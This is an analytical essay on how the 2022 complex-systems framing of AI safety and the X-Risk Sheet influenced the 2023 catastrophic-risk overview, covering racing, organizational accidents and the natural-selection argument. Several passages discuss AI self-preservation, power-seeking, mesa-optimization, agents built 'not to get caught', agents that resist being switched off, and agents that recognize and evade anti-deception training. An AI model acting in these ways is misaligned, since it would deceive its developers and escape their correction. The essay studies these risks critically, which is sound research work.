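# How the 2022 complex-systems framing shaped later AI risk writing and evaluation

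## What the 2022 complex-systems framing said

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. The harms range from everyday accidents to existential risks (x-risks), which could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. Much technical work in the field focuses on the trained model. Researchers test whether it withstands attack, answers honestly, and pursues the goals its designers intended. Other researchers study the organization around the model, including its deadlines, its competitors, its safety staff and the rules it works under.

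The 2022 framing is the wider view that AI safety is a property of a complex sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people and organizations that build and run it and the rules they work under. Dan Hendrycks, then finishing a doctorate at UC Berkeley, and Thomas Woodside argued for this view in a sequence of online posts titled *Pragmatic AI Safety*. In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) worked the same ideas into a guide for machine-learning researchers, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

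The complex-systems framing was one part of a larger programme, *Pragmatic AI Safety*, which has three pillars: use the machine-learning community's existing methods for solving technical problems, avoid making AI more capable in the name of safety, and take a sociotechnical view, because preventing catastrophes also requires better incentives, safety culture and protocols. Woodside and Hendrycks offered the programme as a complement to existing research, but complained that neither the older mathematical work nor the safety teams in industry seriously emphasised sociotechnical factors.

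### Complex systems and the case against root causes

A complex system has many interacting parts whose collective behaviour nobody can explain by studying the parts separately. Woodside and Hendrycks's examples are financial systems, power grids, insect colonies, the weather, living cells and brains. They add that many statistical methods are hard to apply to such systems because the methods assume independence, while the parts depend on one another.

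The 2022 framing treats neural networks, the organizations that operate them and the AI research community as complex systems. It counts a neural network as complex because the network spreads each function over many weak nonlinear connections and organizes its own contents during training. These claims need separate evidence, since a network gaining surprising abilities as it grows does not show whether the company that trained it cuts corners. The claim about organizations matters most for later writing on risk and evaluation.

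In older hazard analysis, an investigator traces an accident back through a chain of events to a root cause. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that a chain can represent only linear causality, in which each event causes the next. An investigator who follows one will miss the feedback loops in real systems, causes that act jointly, and behaviour that no single part has on its own. They recommend asking instead how various conditions contributed to the failure, citing the physician Richard Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). A contributing factor, in this sense, makes an accident more likely without being its single cause.

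In practice, the framing challenged AI safety researchers' habit of asking how any project directly reduces x-risk. Woodside and Hendrycks call the question well-intentioned but think it excludes most of what makes high-risk technology safe. As an analogy, they note that a smoker may never get cancer, and one who does may have got it from something else, yet quitting smoking is plainly a good way to avoid the disease. National wealth similarly reduces childhood mortality, although nobody can credit it with a particular child's survival.

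Those comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem. Researchers can compare many cases of smoking and wealth, but the authors concede that they cannot do this for x-risk, because no one would be left to observe anything after an existential catastrophe. They instead borrow factors that have helped across many other dangerous industries. Drawing on many industries makes them less likely to pick a factor that matters only in one, such as rocketry or nuclear power. However, it does not establish that AI developers belong in the same class as these industries, and the framing depends on that assumption.

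Woodside and Hendrycks raise a second problem, that a project with only a diffuse connection to x-risk can drift until it has none. They want researchers and funders who care about reducing x-risk to monitor such work, and they still expect a causal story for each project, however indirect.

### What came from Perrow and Leveson

Most of this comes from writers on industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the design of some technologies makes serious accidents normal. He wrote that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are so tightly coupled that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. Hendrycks and Mazeika take from him the design rule that systems should be loosely coupled, which makes a rapid cascade of failures less likely and gives operators time to readjust.

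Hendrycks and Mazeika take more from Nancy Leveson, the engineer most closely associated with system safety, a branch of safety engineering. Leveson treats safety as emergent, meaning that it is a property of a whole system and not of its components. A valve can be reliable, for example, but safety is a property of the whole plant, including its operators, managers and inspectors. Hendrycks and Mazeika adapt her diagram of the control structure around an operating process. They also adopt her judgement that, of all the factors, safety culture (the attitudes and beliefs about safety among those who build and operate a system) is "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Their source is a 2020 workshop presentation. Many industries have consulted Leveson, but the paper includes no measurement to support her judgement.

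The older writers disagreed. Todd La Porte, another source for the framing, wrote about high reliability organizations, a label for operators of hazardous technology, such as air traffic control, that avoid catastrophe. Leveson and three colleagues proposed, in the title of a 2009 paper, to move beyond both Perrow's school and La Porte's. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite all of them side by side. They even cite Perrow, along with Leveson, for the claim that these concepts let high-risk systems run "without catastrophes". This is odd because Perrow's book argues that some such systems will have accidents whatever their operators do. Woodside and Hendrycks take a middle position, writing in a parenthesis that catastrophes are not inevitable even though failures are.

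The disagreement matters for tracing influence, though it may not matter much for a practical checklist. A later author who writes about safety as an emergent property, or about high reliability, could have found the idea in any of several literatures decades older than the 2022 framing.

### The risk equation

To make the analysis usable, Hendrycks and Mazeika start from a formula in general risk analysis:

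$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

A hazard is a source of danger with the potential to harm, and in the formula the word stands for how severe and how common that source is. Exposure is how much people or property come into contact with the hazard. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them. The paper calls the equation notional, and the multiplication sign only means that the terms interact. To get an expected risk over several hazards, an analyst would weight each by its probability.

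Their main illustration is a chemical leak, and they match each term to an area of AI research.

| Term | How a chemical plant reduces it | AI research that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Use less dangerous chemicals | Alignment: making a system's own goals and tendencies less dangerous |
| Exposure | Build far from populated areas | Monitoring: detecting misuse, hidden functions and unexpected behaviour |
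| Vulnerability | Give workers protective clothing | Robustness: withstanding attacks and unusual situations |

A fourth research area, systemic safety, acts on all three terms by improving the setting in which people use the system. Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition of hazards includes both those inherent in a technology and systemic hazards, which arise from social factors such as safety culture and management, so a badly run laboratory counts as a hazard itself.

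They then extend the formula to allow for recovery:

$$\text{Risk} = \frac{\text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}}{\text{Ability to cope}}$$

If people lose control of a very capable AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, and the authors conclude that the risk is "limitlessly great". This is clear enough as a warning, but it doesn't help set priorities where the authors most want to set them. Because the extended equation divides by the ability to cope, the risk stays unbounded even if the hazard is halved, so the equation cannot rank two existential risks or show that a safety measure helped. Their separate logarithmic count of reliability works better for this, with each further step cutting the chance of permanent failure tenfold.

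### Systemic factors and levels of scope

The paper discusses organizations most in its list of systemic factors, which begins with safety culture. Safety team resources covers whether a safety team exists, how many people it has, and how much computing power and data-collection budget it gets. Incentive structure includes whether the field rewards safety improvements that do not make AI more capable. Leadership epistemics is the awareness and prudence of leaders. Productivity pressure and competition pressure push teams to cut corners, ignore troubling signs or race to the bottom, while social pressure, rules and regulations can discourage this.

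Other entries are closer to engineering. Cheaper safety features are more likely to end up in a design. Cuts to inspection and maintenance make failures more likely. Too many false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which operators stop heeding warnings. The list also includes general design principles, such as overlapping layers of defence and giving each agent only the permissions it needs.

Anomaly detection, the automatic flagging of unusual inputs or behaviour, is the framing's running example of how a technical project can affect such factors. A better detector raises fewer false alarms, which reduces alarm fatigue. It can also automate part of the reporting of problems and make inspection easier. These benefits don't fix a particular failure, so a researcher who had to name the one disaster the project prevents would have to leave them out.

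Hendrycks and Mazeika do not estimate how much any factor on the list contributes or how one changes the effect of another, even though they gave up on root causes because factors interact. An outsider with access could count the people on a safety team or measure the computing power it receives, but there is no comparable unit for leadership epistemics.

The paper also sorts risks by scope:

- AI system risks concern whether an individual system can operate safely. Anomalous inputs, adversaries and abilities that emerge unexpectedly belong here.
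- Operational risks concern whether an organization can run a system safely. The examples are alarm fatigue, theft of the model, a weak safety culture and competitive pressures that undervalue safety.
- Institutional and societal risks concern whether society, or the institutions with decisive influence over AI, can act in an informed and prudent way. An AI arms race is the leading example.

Competition appears at two levels, as pressure inside a company and as a race between actors. It can therefore support recommendations to managers or to governments, but the distinction between levels does not establish which should come first.

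### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the X-Risk Sheet, a form for researchers to apply the analysis to their own safety papers. It has fifteen items, seven for written answers and eight with a box to tick. Items 1 to 8 cover the work's long-term effect on advanced AI. Items 9 to 14 cover whether it improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, and item 15 is for anything else. Item 2 covers direct effects on a hazard or failure mode. Item 3 covers diffuse effects, and its guidance lists possible contributing factors, including interlocks and whistleblowers.

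The appendix has five completed sheets. One covers a well-known 2018 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on deliberately distorted pictures to make it harder for an attacker to fool. Hendrycks and Mazeika tick item 8, "Competitive Pressures", which records whether the approach trades off strongly against capability or economic usefulness. Under item 15, they explain that adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, makes training less efficient and is harder to implement, so most real-world image classification goes without it. According to the guidance, a method that is very sensitive to competition is probably not viable unless firm regulations require it. The 2022 framing is most useful here, because it connects a property of a training method to a conclusion about law.

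A weakness of the form is that it sets no threshold for the diffuse effects claimed under item 3 and includes no outside check, though item 10 does make researchers name a way in which their own work could do harm. Four of the five example sheets claim some benefit to safety culture. The adversarial-training sheet does so because the work created a metric and so helped to build the field. One sheet justifies the claim only by saying that the paper introduced new ideas relevant to safety, which is true of nearly any safety paper. Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in all five sheets themselves, three of them for other people's papers, so the appendix shows only that the form works when its designers use it.

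### What was already in place in 2021

Several of these ideas predate 2022. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. They warned that competition could lead companies to take shortcuts, citing Boeing, which pressured inspectors and accepted unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with its competitors. Two crashes within five months killed 346 people. They also cited Leveson, suggested that high reliability organizations might run future AI systems, and illustrated several lines of safety research as overlapping layers of protection.

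The three levels of scope are older still. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted them from a risk framework in the US Defense Department's 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, replacing its category for personnel management with one for machine-learning systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika credit both predecessors. Dating every passage is hard because the current version of *Unsolved Problems* is a revision from June 2022, the month *X-Risk Analysis* came out. The risk equation comes from general risk analysis, so its presence in a later text would be weak evidence that the text drew on the 2022 framing.

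The earlier paper defined systemic safety fairly narrowly, as using machine learning to reduce hazards in the surroundings of an AI system. The two research problems under that heading were automated cyberdefence and tools to help leaders forecast events and make decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues justified the second with the example of nuclear weapons, which were dependable technology but were especially unsafe during the Cold War because of misunderstanding and political turbulence. They considered policy and governance integral to safe deployment, but they wrote for technical readers and covered only technical research.

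Earlier writing treated competition and culture as reasons to worry about AI safety. The 2022 framing treated them as parts of the system whose safety an analyst has to assess, and used the argument from complex systems to explain why an analyst could not leave them out. The explicit criticism of the idea of root causes, the long list of organizational factors and the X-Risk Sheet came with that change.

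The research agenda hardly changed. The twelve research directions in the appendix to *X-Risk Analysis* are all machine-learning research. The appendix adds cooperative AI to systemic safety, an addition Hendrycks and colleagues had already mentioned as possible. None of the directions covers how to measure safety culture, how laboratories should report incidents, or how competition affects a safety team. Hendrycks and Mazeika told readers that organizations matter a great deal, but they put policy work outside their scope and left others to work out how to study organizations.

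### The claim that the theory predicts

In the posts, Woodside and Hendrycks go further and call complex-systems theory a "predictive—not just explanatory" model for various problems, including AI safety. Their evidence is a set of maxims, each paired with a counterpart in AI. Most of the maxims come from *The Systems Bible*, a partly humorous book by John Gall that dates back to 1975.

One maxim holds that systems develop goals of their own as soon as they exist. In AI, this corresponds to a system that seeks power or tries to preserve itself because doing so helps with whatever task it has. Another holds that the goals of a system's parts come before the goal of the whole, as when a department captures power inside a company. Woodside and Hendrycks connect this with mesa-optimization, in which a trained model pursues a different objective from the one used to train it, and they say systems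 theory had predicted the phenomenon in general form for decades. They apply a further maxim, that a large system does not behave like the small one it grew from, to abilities that appear only at scale, and warn that a well-aligned small model may not stay aligned when developers enlarge it.

The matches are suggestive, and one reader singled out the mesa-optimization parallel for praise, but "predictive" is too strong a word for the theory. AI safety researchers were already discussing self-preservation and mesa-optimization when the posts came out, so the matches show only that the old maxims fit known ideas. None of the maxims comes with a date, a magnitude or an outcome that would count against it. According to one of them, nobody can ordinarily predict how a complex system will fail by looking at its structure. The theory does provide useful advice, such as to enlarge systems with care,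 test them and expect surprises.

### Objections from readers

Readers of the posts objected in the comments, most effectively on diversification. Woodside and Hendrycks had argued that a research community should spread its effort over many approaches, as an investor holds a portfolio. One commenter replied that the analogy was mistaken because investors diversify to reduce variance, the spread of possible outcomes, and accept a lower expected return in exchange. People trying to prevent extinction want the largest expected reduction in its probability, and they probably don't care about the variance of that reduction. How to allocate people then depends on what each is good at and on whether a field gains more or less from each additional researcher. The commenter also noted that alignment research might lower the risk only once it is fully mature, in which case the best policy could be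 to put everyone on the path most likely to lead to human-level AI.

The posts themselves contain the makings of a reply. Woodside and Hendrycks expect many safety factors to combine by multiplication, so that neglecting one amounts to setting it to zero. Suppose a community divides one unit of effort between two factors, giving $x$ to one and $1-x$ to the other, and the benefit is the product:

$$B(x) = x(1-x)$$

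The benefit is zero at either extreme and reaches its maximum of one quarter with an even split. Spreading effort is better here on expected value alone. But if the two are rival technical approaches, where either would be enough and each works only if it receives the whole unit, an even split achieves nothing.

The dispute is therefore about whether the items in the portfolio are complements or substitutes. A safety technique and an organization willing to pay for it are complements, so the multiplicative argument gives a sound reason to work on both. Competing technical agendas look more like substitutes, and for those the commenter's argument is stronger, although the commenter grants that there is value in learning which agendas work. The posts don't distinguish the two cases. Their main example of bad allocation, which involves rival technical agendas, is that safety researchers long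 concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, while the wider field was making progress with other kinds of deep learning. A reader asked how the two could be rivals when modern reinforcement learning uses deep networks. The reply acknowledged the overlap and said that "deep learning" often refers to the parts that are not reinforcement learning.

Another commenter disputed the rejection of reductionism, saying that epidemiological models break a nonlinear system into parts and still give useful, if statistical, answers, whereas the posts themselves split a nonlinear system into separate considerations and bulleted lists. This criticism of the posts is fair, and it also applies to the X-Risk Sheet. However, the 2022 framing only needs to reject explaining accidents by a single root cause, and the evidence against that is much stronger than the evidence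 against taking systems apart to study them.

Another worry was that if one company invests in safety culture and its rival spends the money on capabilities, the rival gets ahead, which leaves the question of who will enforce the culture. The appeal to firm regulation in the guidance for item 8 partly answers this. The same commenter pointed out that engineers developed systems theory for technologies that allow a second attempt, and that there is no second attempt after a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. This objection is harder to answer, and Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves observe that rules and social pressure often address failures retroactively, which is no use after an existential one. Their remedies are to build safety in early and to learn from near-misses, and both assume that small failures will resemble the large one closely enough to be informative about it.

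### Four traces of influence

If the 2022 framing affected later work, there should be evidence of it, such as reused text, citation or acknowledgement, shared vocabulary without citation, or changed practice.

Reused text is the hardest evidence of influence to dismiss, because when a distinctive sentence or example appears in two works, either one author had seen the other's text or both had seen a third. In the earlier papers, Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate how a model might express uncertainty with a sample forecast that gives event A a 60 per cent chance if event B occurs and 25 per cent if it does not. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the same sample with the same numbers. Since Hendrycks is an author of both papers, the repetition shows continuity in his own writing but not that he persuaded anyone else.

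A bibliography entry alone shows only that authors knew of a work, just as an acknowledgement shows that they knew of a person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists *X-Risk Analysis* as reference 102 and, a few lines later, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, an engineering handbook by Heather Adkins and colleagues that *X-Risk Analysis* also cites. The bibliography therefore contains both a direct link and a common source, and readers can tell which idea came from where only by checking the passages that use them. It matters just as much which work is cited. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) credits *Unsolved Problems* with a wider scope for safety than an influential 2016 list of problems, because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. This credit is for the four research areas from 2021 and doesn't concern root causes or complex systems.

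Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of influence when the terms are widely used. Other industries used "safety culture" and "defence in depth" long before anyone applied them to language models, and a government office could have learned them from its own engineers. An unusual phrase such as "leadership epistemics" would be stronger evidence, especially if it appeared with several other terms from the 2022 list.

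Changed practice means that a laboratory, institute or regulator began to do something differently, such as studying people using a system as well as the model alone, or looking for contributing factors after an incident. Showing this requires a comparison of practice before and after the 2022 works, and a reason to connect the change with them. The X-Risk Sheet would make an unusually clear test, because Hendrycks and Mazeika supplied a template, and a completed sheet in a paper by someone unconnected to them would almost certainly have come from theirs. Most changes will be more ambiguous. For example, an investigator who looks past the root cause of an AI incident may have read Hendrycks or may have learned to do this while training in aviation.

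## Organizational risks and racing in the 2023 catastrophic-risk overviews

In June 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, who between them had written the 2022 texts, published a much broader survey. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* is for a general audience, with illustrations, short fictional stories and answers to common questions. The authors, by then all at the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, sort the sources of catastrophe into four categories:

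- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to cause large-scale harm, for example by engineering a pandemic or entrenching a surveillance state.
- AI race: competition between companies or states pushes each to deploy unsafe AI or to cede control to it.
- Organizational risks: a developer or deployer causes a catastrophe by accident, leak or neglect of safety.
- Rogue AIs: people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

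They match the categories to intentional, environmental, accidental and internal causes, citing a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The outline therefore draws partly on a source older than the 2022 framing, but the content under the headings continues that framing.

### Where the 2022 factors went

Hendrycks and Mazeika had listed their systemic factors in one long paragraph, without grouping them. In 2023, most of these factors fell into two of the four categories.

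| Factor in 2022 | Place in 2023 | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition pressure | AI race | Promoted to a category of its own |
| Productivity pressure | AI race, and the account of the Challenger disaster | Dropped as a separate factor |
| Rules and regulations, social pressure | AI race, malicious use | Regulation promoted to a main remedy, with legal liability added; social pressure mostly dropped |
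| Safety feature costs | AI race | Kept only in the argument that careful firms lose to careless ones |
| Safety culture | Organizational risks | Promoted, with a fuller description |
| Safety team resources | Organizational risks | Kept, with a numerical target added |
| Incentive structure | Organizational risks, AI race | Split between research norms and market incentives |
| Leadership epistemics | Organizational risks | Phrase dropped; a chief risk officer and formal decision procedures added |
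| Inspection and maintenance | Organizational risks | Kept as audits and red teaming (hiring people to attack a system and find its faults) |
| Monitoring and alarm fatigue | Organizational risks | Alarm fatigue kept in a sentence; monitoring spread over several categories |
| Safe design principles | Organizational risks | Kept, except that least privilege and transparency left the list |

Competition's place in the framework changed the most. The 2022 paper had put pressure inside a company and an arms race at different levels of scope, and the 2023 category covers both. This makes racing much easier to see, but it removes competition from the account of organizations. That account then needs examples of organizations that failed without competitive pressure, and the examples chosen are a problem.

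The emphasis on safety culture also changed. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika adopted Leveson's judgement that culture was the most important thing to fix. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls it "one of the most important human factors" and describes it in more practical terms, as a culture in which leaders commit to safety, everyone takes personal responsibility for it, and staff can raise problems without fear of retribution.

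"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" omits the 2022 risk equation, the logarithmic count of reliability, the X-Risk Sheet and the explicit criticism of the search for root causes. It even describes its categories as four "proximate causes". The argument for diffuse effects survives near the end, where the paper recommends broad interventions alongside targeted ones and warns, in a phrase from the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, that society could "drift into danger" by ignoring lesser harms. One example of how risks connect is a simple chain, in which a race leads a company to cut its security budget, a model leaks, and someone malicious gets hold of it. That example doesn't need the complex-systems theory of 2022, but another does because it is a loop: under pressure, a careless research team mistakes more capable AI for safer AI, which speeds up development and intensifies the competition.

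The 2022 paper also listed eight speculative hazards, and in 2023 the explanation of two of them shifted from the model to the people around it. Enfeeblement, the loss of human know-how through delegating work to machines, became a result of the race, because companies that refuse to delegate lose to those that do. Emergent functionality, meaning abilities that appear in a model unexpectedly, had been a risk of the individual AI system and became a reason for organizations to expect accidents. Of the other six hazards, weaponization, value lock-in and eroded epistemics are under malicious use, and deception, power-seeking and the gaming of faulty objectives are under rogue AIs.

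Comparing texts by the same people can show which ideas they kept and when they introduced new ones. Both papers illustrate enfeeblement with the film *WALL-E* and adapt Leveson's diagram of a control structure, so there is clearly continuity between them. But the comparison cannot show that the framing persuaded anyone else, or separate the effect of the 2022 paper from that of its sources, since the authors could have reread Leveson. In 2023 they cite *X-Risk Analysis* for the point that intelligence can help or harm safety, but they cite Leveson, La Porte and other writers directly on safety culture and high reliability organizations.

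The comparison also weakens one possible test of influence, which is to search for unusual phrases such as "leadership epistemics". The authors dropped that phrase within about a year, so its absence from other writing is hardly evidence against influence.

### The race as a collective-action problem

In a collective-action problem, each party does what is best for itself and the result is worse for all. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside use the nuclear arms race as their model. Neither superpower wanted the danger, but each saw the other's arsenal as a threat to its survival and built more weapons in response. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

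They apply this to AI with a hypothetical military decision. Leaders estimate that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent chance of losing control of them, which could lead to extinction, and that holding back carries a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Because people fighting a war often think their survival is at stake, the authors conclude that rational leaders may accept the 10 per cent risk.

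The example covers one side's decision, but its logic applies equally to the opponent. If two rivals each take an independent 10 per cent risk, the chance that at least one of them causes the catastrophe is

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^2 = 0.19$$

If the two were evenly matched before automating, neither has gained an advantage once both have done so, and both now face a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe. With five such rivals, the chance would be about 41 per cent.

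Whether joining in is rational depends on how much worse the catastrophe is than defeat. Let $C$ be the loss a leader attaches to the catastrophe and $D$ the loss attached to defeat. Assume that the rival is already taking its gamble, and that a war follows unless the catastrophe comes first. A state that holds back loses that war with a probability of 0.99, while a state that joins in has even odds. The expected losses are:

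$$\text{Hold back: } 0.10C + 0.90 \times 0.99D = 0.10C + 0.891D$$

$$\text{Join in: } 0.19C + 0.81 \times 0.50D = 0.19C + 0.405D$$

Joining in is better when $0.09C < 0.486D$, that is, when the catastrophe is less than 5.4 times as bad as defeat. A government that regards defeat as the end of everything it cares about will join, but one that considers human extinction ten times worse than its own defeat will hold back, even though it knows it will almost certainly lose. The argument therefore holds only if leaders care much more about their own country than about everybody else, which is a plausible assumption about wartime governments.

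The 19 per cent figure is less secure because it assumes the two risks are independent. If both sides use the same flawed method and would fail together, the joint risk could be as low as 10 per cent. It could also be higher than 19 per cent if the systems set each other off. The overview describes such a scenario, a "flash war" in which automated defences mistake a malfunction for an attack and retaliate against each other before humans can intervene. The scenario is modelled on the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms amplified each other's movements and a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes.

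*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites some contemporary evidence of racing between companies. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, chief executive Satya Nadella said that a race had started and that the company would move fast. Within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things that could be fixed later. These statements show that people in the industry thought they were racing, but not how much testing Microsoft would have done without a competitor.

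The older industrial cases involve different kinds of pressure. Ford designed the Pinto in 25 months as imports took more of the American market, and put the fuel tank where it could explode in a rear collision. Boeing's 737 MAX, which Hendrycks and colleagues had already used as an example in 2021, was also developed in a hurry. At the Bhopal pesticide plant in India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984, the owners had cut maintenance and training as profits fell. Because that company was short of money rather than rushing a product to market, a rule that slowed product launches would not have helped there, though it might have helped at Ford.

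The authors conclude from these arguments that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely cause will be a failure to cooperate in ending the races. This is their strongest judgement about priorities, but they present it as their view and offer no estimate for any of the four categories. An estimate would also be hard to interpret, because they say a race raises the other risks, so a catastrophe after a rushed launch and a leak would belong to several categories at once. Racing is better understood as a contributing factor in the 2022 sense. The judgement then means that racing contributes to more of the likely catastrophes than anything else does, which is plausible but needs more support than a handful of cases.

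Their remedies aim at the structure of the problem. Regulation would hold every company to the same standard, so that none would lose business by being careful. International agreements with verification would do the same for states. A joint public project, modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, could eventually replace some of the competitors. They also want humans to confirm important decisions, above all any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Competition threatens this last remedy most, because waiting for human confirmation slows a military down.

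### The evolutionary argument

The collective-action argument concerns choices by governments and companies. The overview adds a longer-term argument about which AI systems those choices would produce, and takes it from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), published three months earlier. Hendrycks argues that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, because natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and tends to produce selfish behaviour.

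Hendrycks uses the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which don't require genes. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and different variants must spread at different rates. AI agents could meet all three conditions, because developers build many different agents, base new ones on old ones, and make more of those that sell.

An agent is selfish, in the sense used here, if its behaviour spreads its own information (its code, design or habits) at the expense of others, whether or not it intends to. Hendrycks's main example compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes do better for its owner, and other companies will copy it, even though nobody set out to build a criminal agent. The overview extends the point to agents that people find too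 charming or too useful to switch off.

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which the theorist George Price published in 1970 and which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is how strongly an agent has the trait, and $w$ is how many successors it leaves. The covariance is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The other term measures how successors differ from the agents they came from, including anything developers train out of them. Lewontin's conditions make selection possible, but they don't determine how large these terms are or which one is larger.

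If agents willing to break the law start as 1 per cent of the population and leave 10 per cent more successors per generation than law-abiding ones, they become the majority after 49 generations. If developers find and delete a tenth of these agents in each generation, the agents' relative growth falls to $1.1 \times 0.9 = 0.99$, and they slowly die out. Hendrycks writes that because selection is "assured given basic conditions", only its intensity remains in question. In this example, the intensity determines whether the agents willing to break the law become the majority or die out.

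Hendrycks argues that competition heavily constrains developers' choices about which agents to build, in reply to the objection that developers select agents much as breeders select dogs. A company that picks a gentler agent loses ground to others, while picking the most competitive one produces the same result as natural selection. He adds that training against deception can fail when an agent can recognize the training, and that it may be too late to remove an agent that many people depend on.

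This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that good intentions will be enough. But Hendrycks also suggests that, on this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. If every commercial choice counts as natural selection, the claim that natural selection dominates no longer predicts much. His appendix states the conditions more carefully. It follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in requiring that agents pass on variation "without developmental bias". Developers who retrain each new model to be more honest introduce such a bias. Godfrey-Smith's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so selection may still occur, but it is less certain than Hendrycks makes it sound.

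Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also a problem, because under it an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless has behaved selfishly even if it has no idea what a human is. It is then easy to show that selfish systems will spread, since useful software has displaced workers for decades. But this doesn't show that those systems will deceive their owners or resist deactivation, and the catastrophic conclusion depends on traits like these. Hendrycks could answer that people can lose control of their future by handing over one job after another, without any deception. That worry is coherent, but it is about dependence, and an argument about lions killing cubs adds little to it.

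The overview argues that evolution could shape AI fast enough to matter because its speed depends on the number of generations rather than years. It says that bacteria evolve quickly and software even more quickly. Hendrycks imagines millions of AI generations within a human lifetime, which would require AI systems to design their successors with little human involvement. While people still train, test and release each major version, there are far fewer generations and many more chances to intervene.

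Cooperation also evolves, and humans are the best-known case. Hendrycks argues at length in the paper that the usual mechanisms would not protect people. Reciprocity requires each party to have something to offer, and slow humans would have little to offer much faster machines. Kin selection, which favours helping relatives, would lead AIs to help similar AIs. These arguments are persuasive if machines already outclass people at nearly everything, but less so for the period before that, when AI companies still need customers, electricity and permission to operate.

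The best answer to Hendrycks's pessimism is in his own paper, where he notes in a table of ten things that evolve that regulations can influence the fitness of a car design. A law that makes dangerous cars unprofitable changes which cars survive, without requiring manufacturers to be virtuous. The evolutionary argument therefore supports the same remedy as the collective-action argument. It also makes the concern about competition less dependent on any single company or model because it applies to a whole population of them, which fits the complex-systems view. The paper cites *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* from 2021 but not *X-Risk Analysis*.

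### Why organizations should expect accidents

The chapter on organizational risks is in some tension with the evolutionary argument. OpenAI and Anthropic began with a strong emphasis on safety or public benefit and later turned to commerce. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside conclude that the values of the companies' employees "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures". If so, telling a company to improve its safety culture would be pointless. The two chapters are consistent only if regulation or coordination first makes the race less intense, or if the claim about employees' values is an exaggeration.

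Their case for expecting accidents starts from Perrow's point about unforeseen interactions. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a maintenance tag, which nobody would have listed as a hazard, covered the lights showing the position of valves in the emergency feedwater lines, and the operators failed to notice that a critical valve was closed.

The authors think AI is at a disadvantage compared with nuclear power in two respects. Engineers understand the theory behind a reactor and can buy highly reliable parts, whereas deep learning systems are unreliable and their developers cannot fully explain how they work. New abilities also appear without warning. Flaws can stay hidden even in a system that seems to have mastered its task. For example, researchers found a strategy that let amateurs consistently beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human who doesn't know the trick.

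They conclude that an organization should focus on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes. They also use Perrow more accurately than the 2022 paper did, citing him for the claim that accidents are inevitable and La Porte for the claim that some organizations still avoid catastrophes. Separating accidents from catastrophes in this way works as long as people have time to intervene between the two. They may have very little time if a model is stolen, because anyone can then copy and distribute it.

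Most of the remedies are procedures that a company could adopt immediately. It would hire outside red teams, release models in stages, and plan for security breaches and for AI systems that behave destructively. A chief risk officer would review decisions to train or deploy a model, and an internal audit team would report directly to the board. Before training began, the company would have to show that its plans were safe, rather than leave critics to prove they were dangerous. It would protect its models in proportion to their value, eventually matching the security of the best intelligence agencies, because foreign states may try to steal them. At least 30 per cent of its research scientists would work on safety.

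The 30 per cent figure makes "safety team resources" something an outsider could check. For comparison, the overview counts fifty papers on general capabilities for every one on safety across the field. It doesn't explain why 30 per cent would be enough, and a company could reach that figure by relabelling people. The overview calls this danger safetywashing, a term that also covers presenting a more capable model as a safer one. To guard against it, the overview proposes measuring safety and general capabilities together and counting only improvements in safety relative to general capabilities.

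To explain how the measures combine, the overview uses the Swiss cheese model, in which each layer of defence has holes but the layers cover for one another. Suppose there are three layers and each misses one problem in ten. If they fail independently, a problem gets through all three with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

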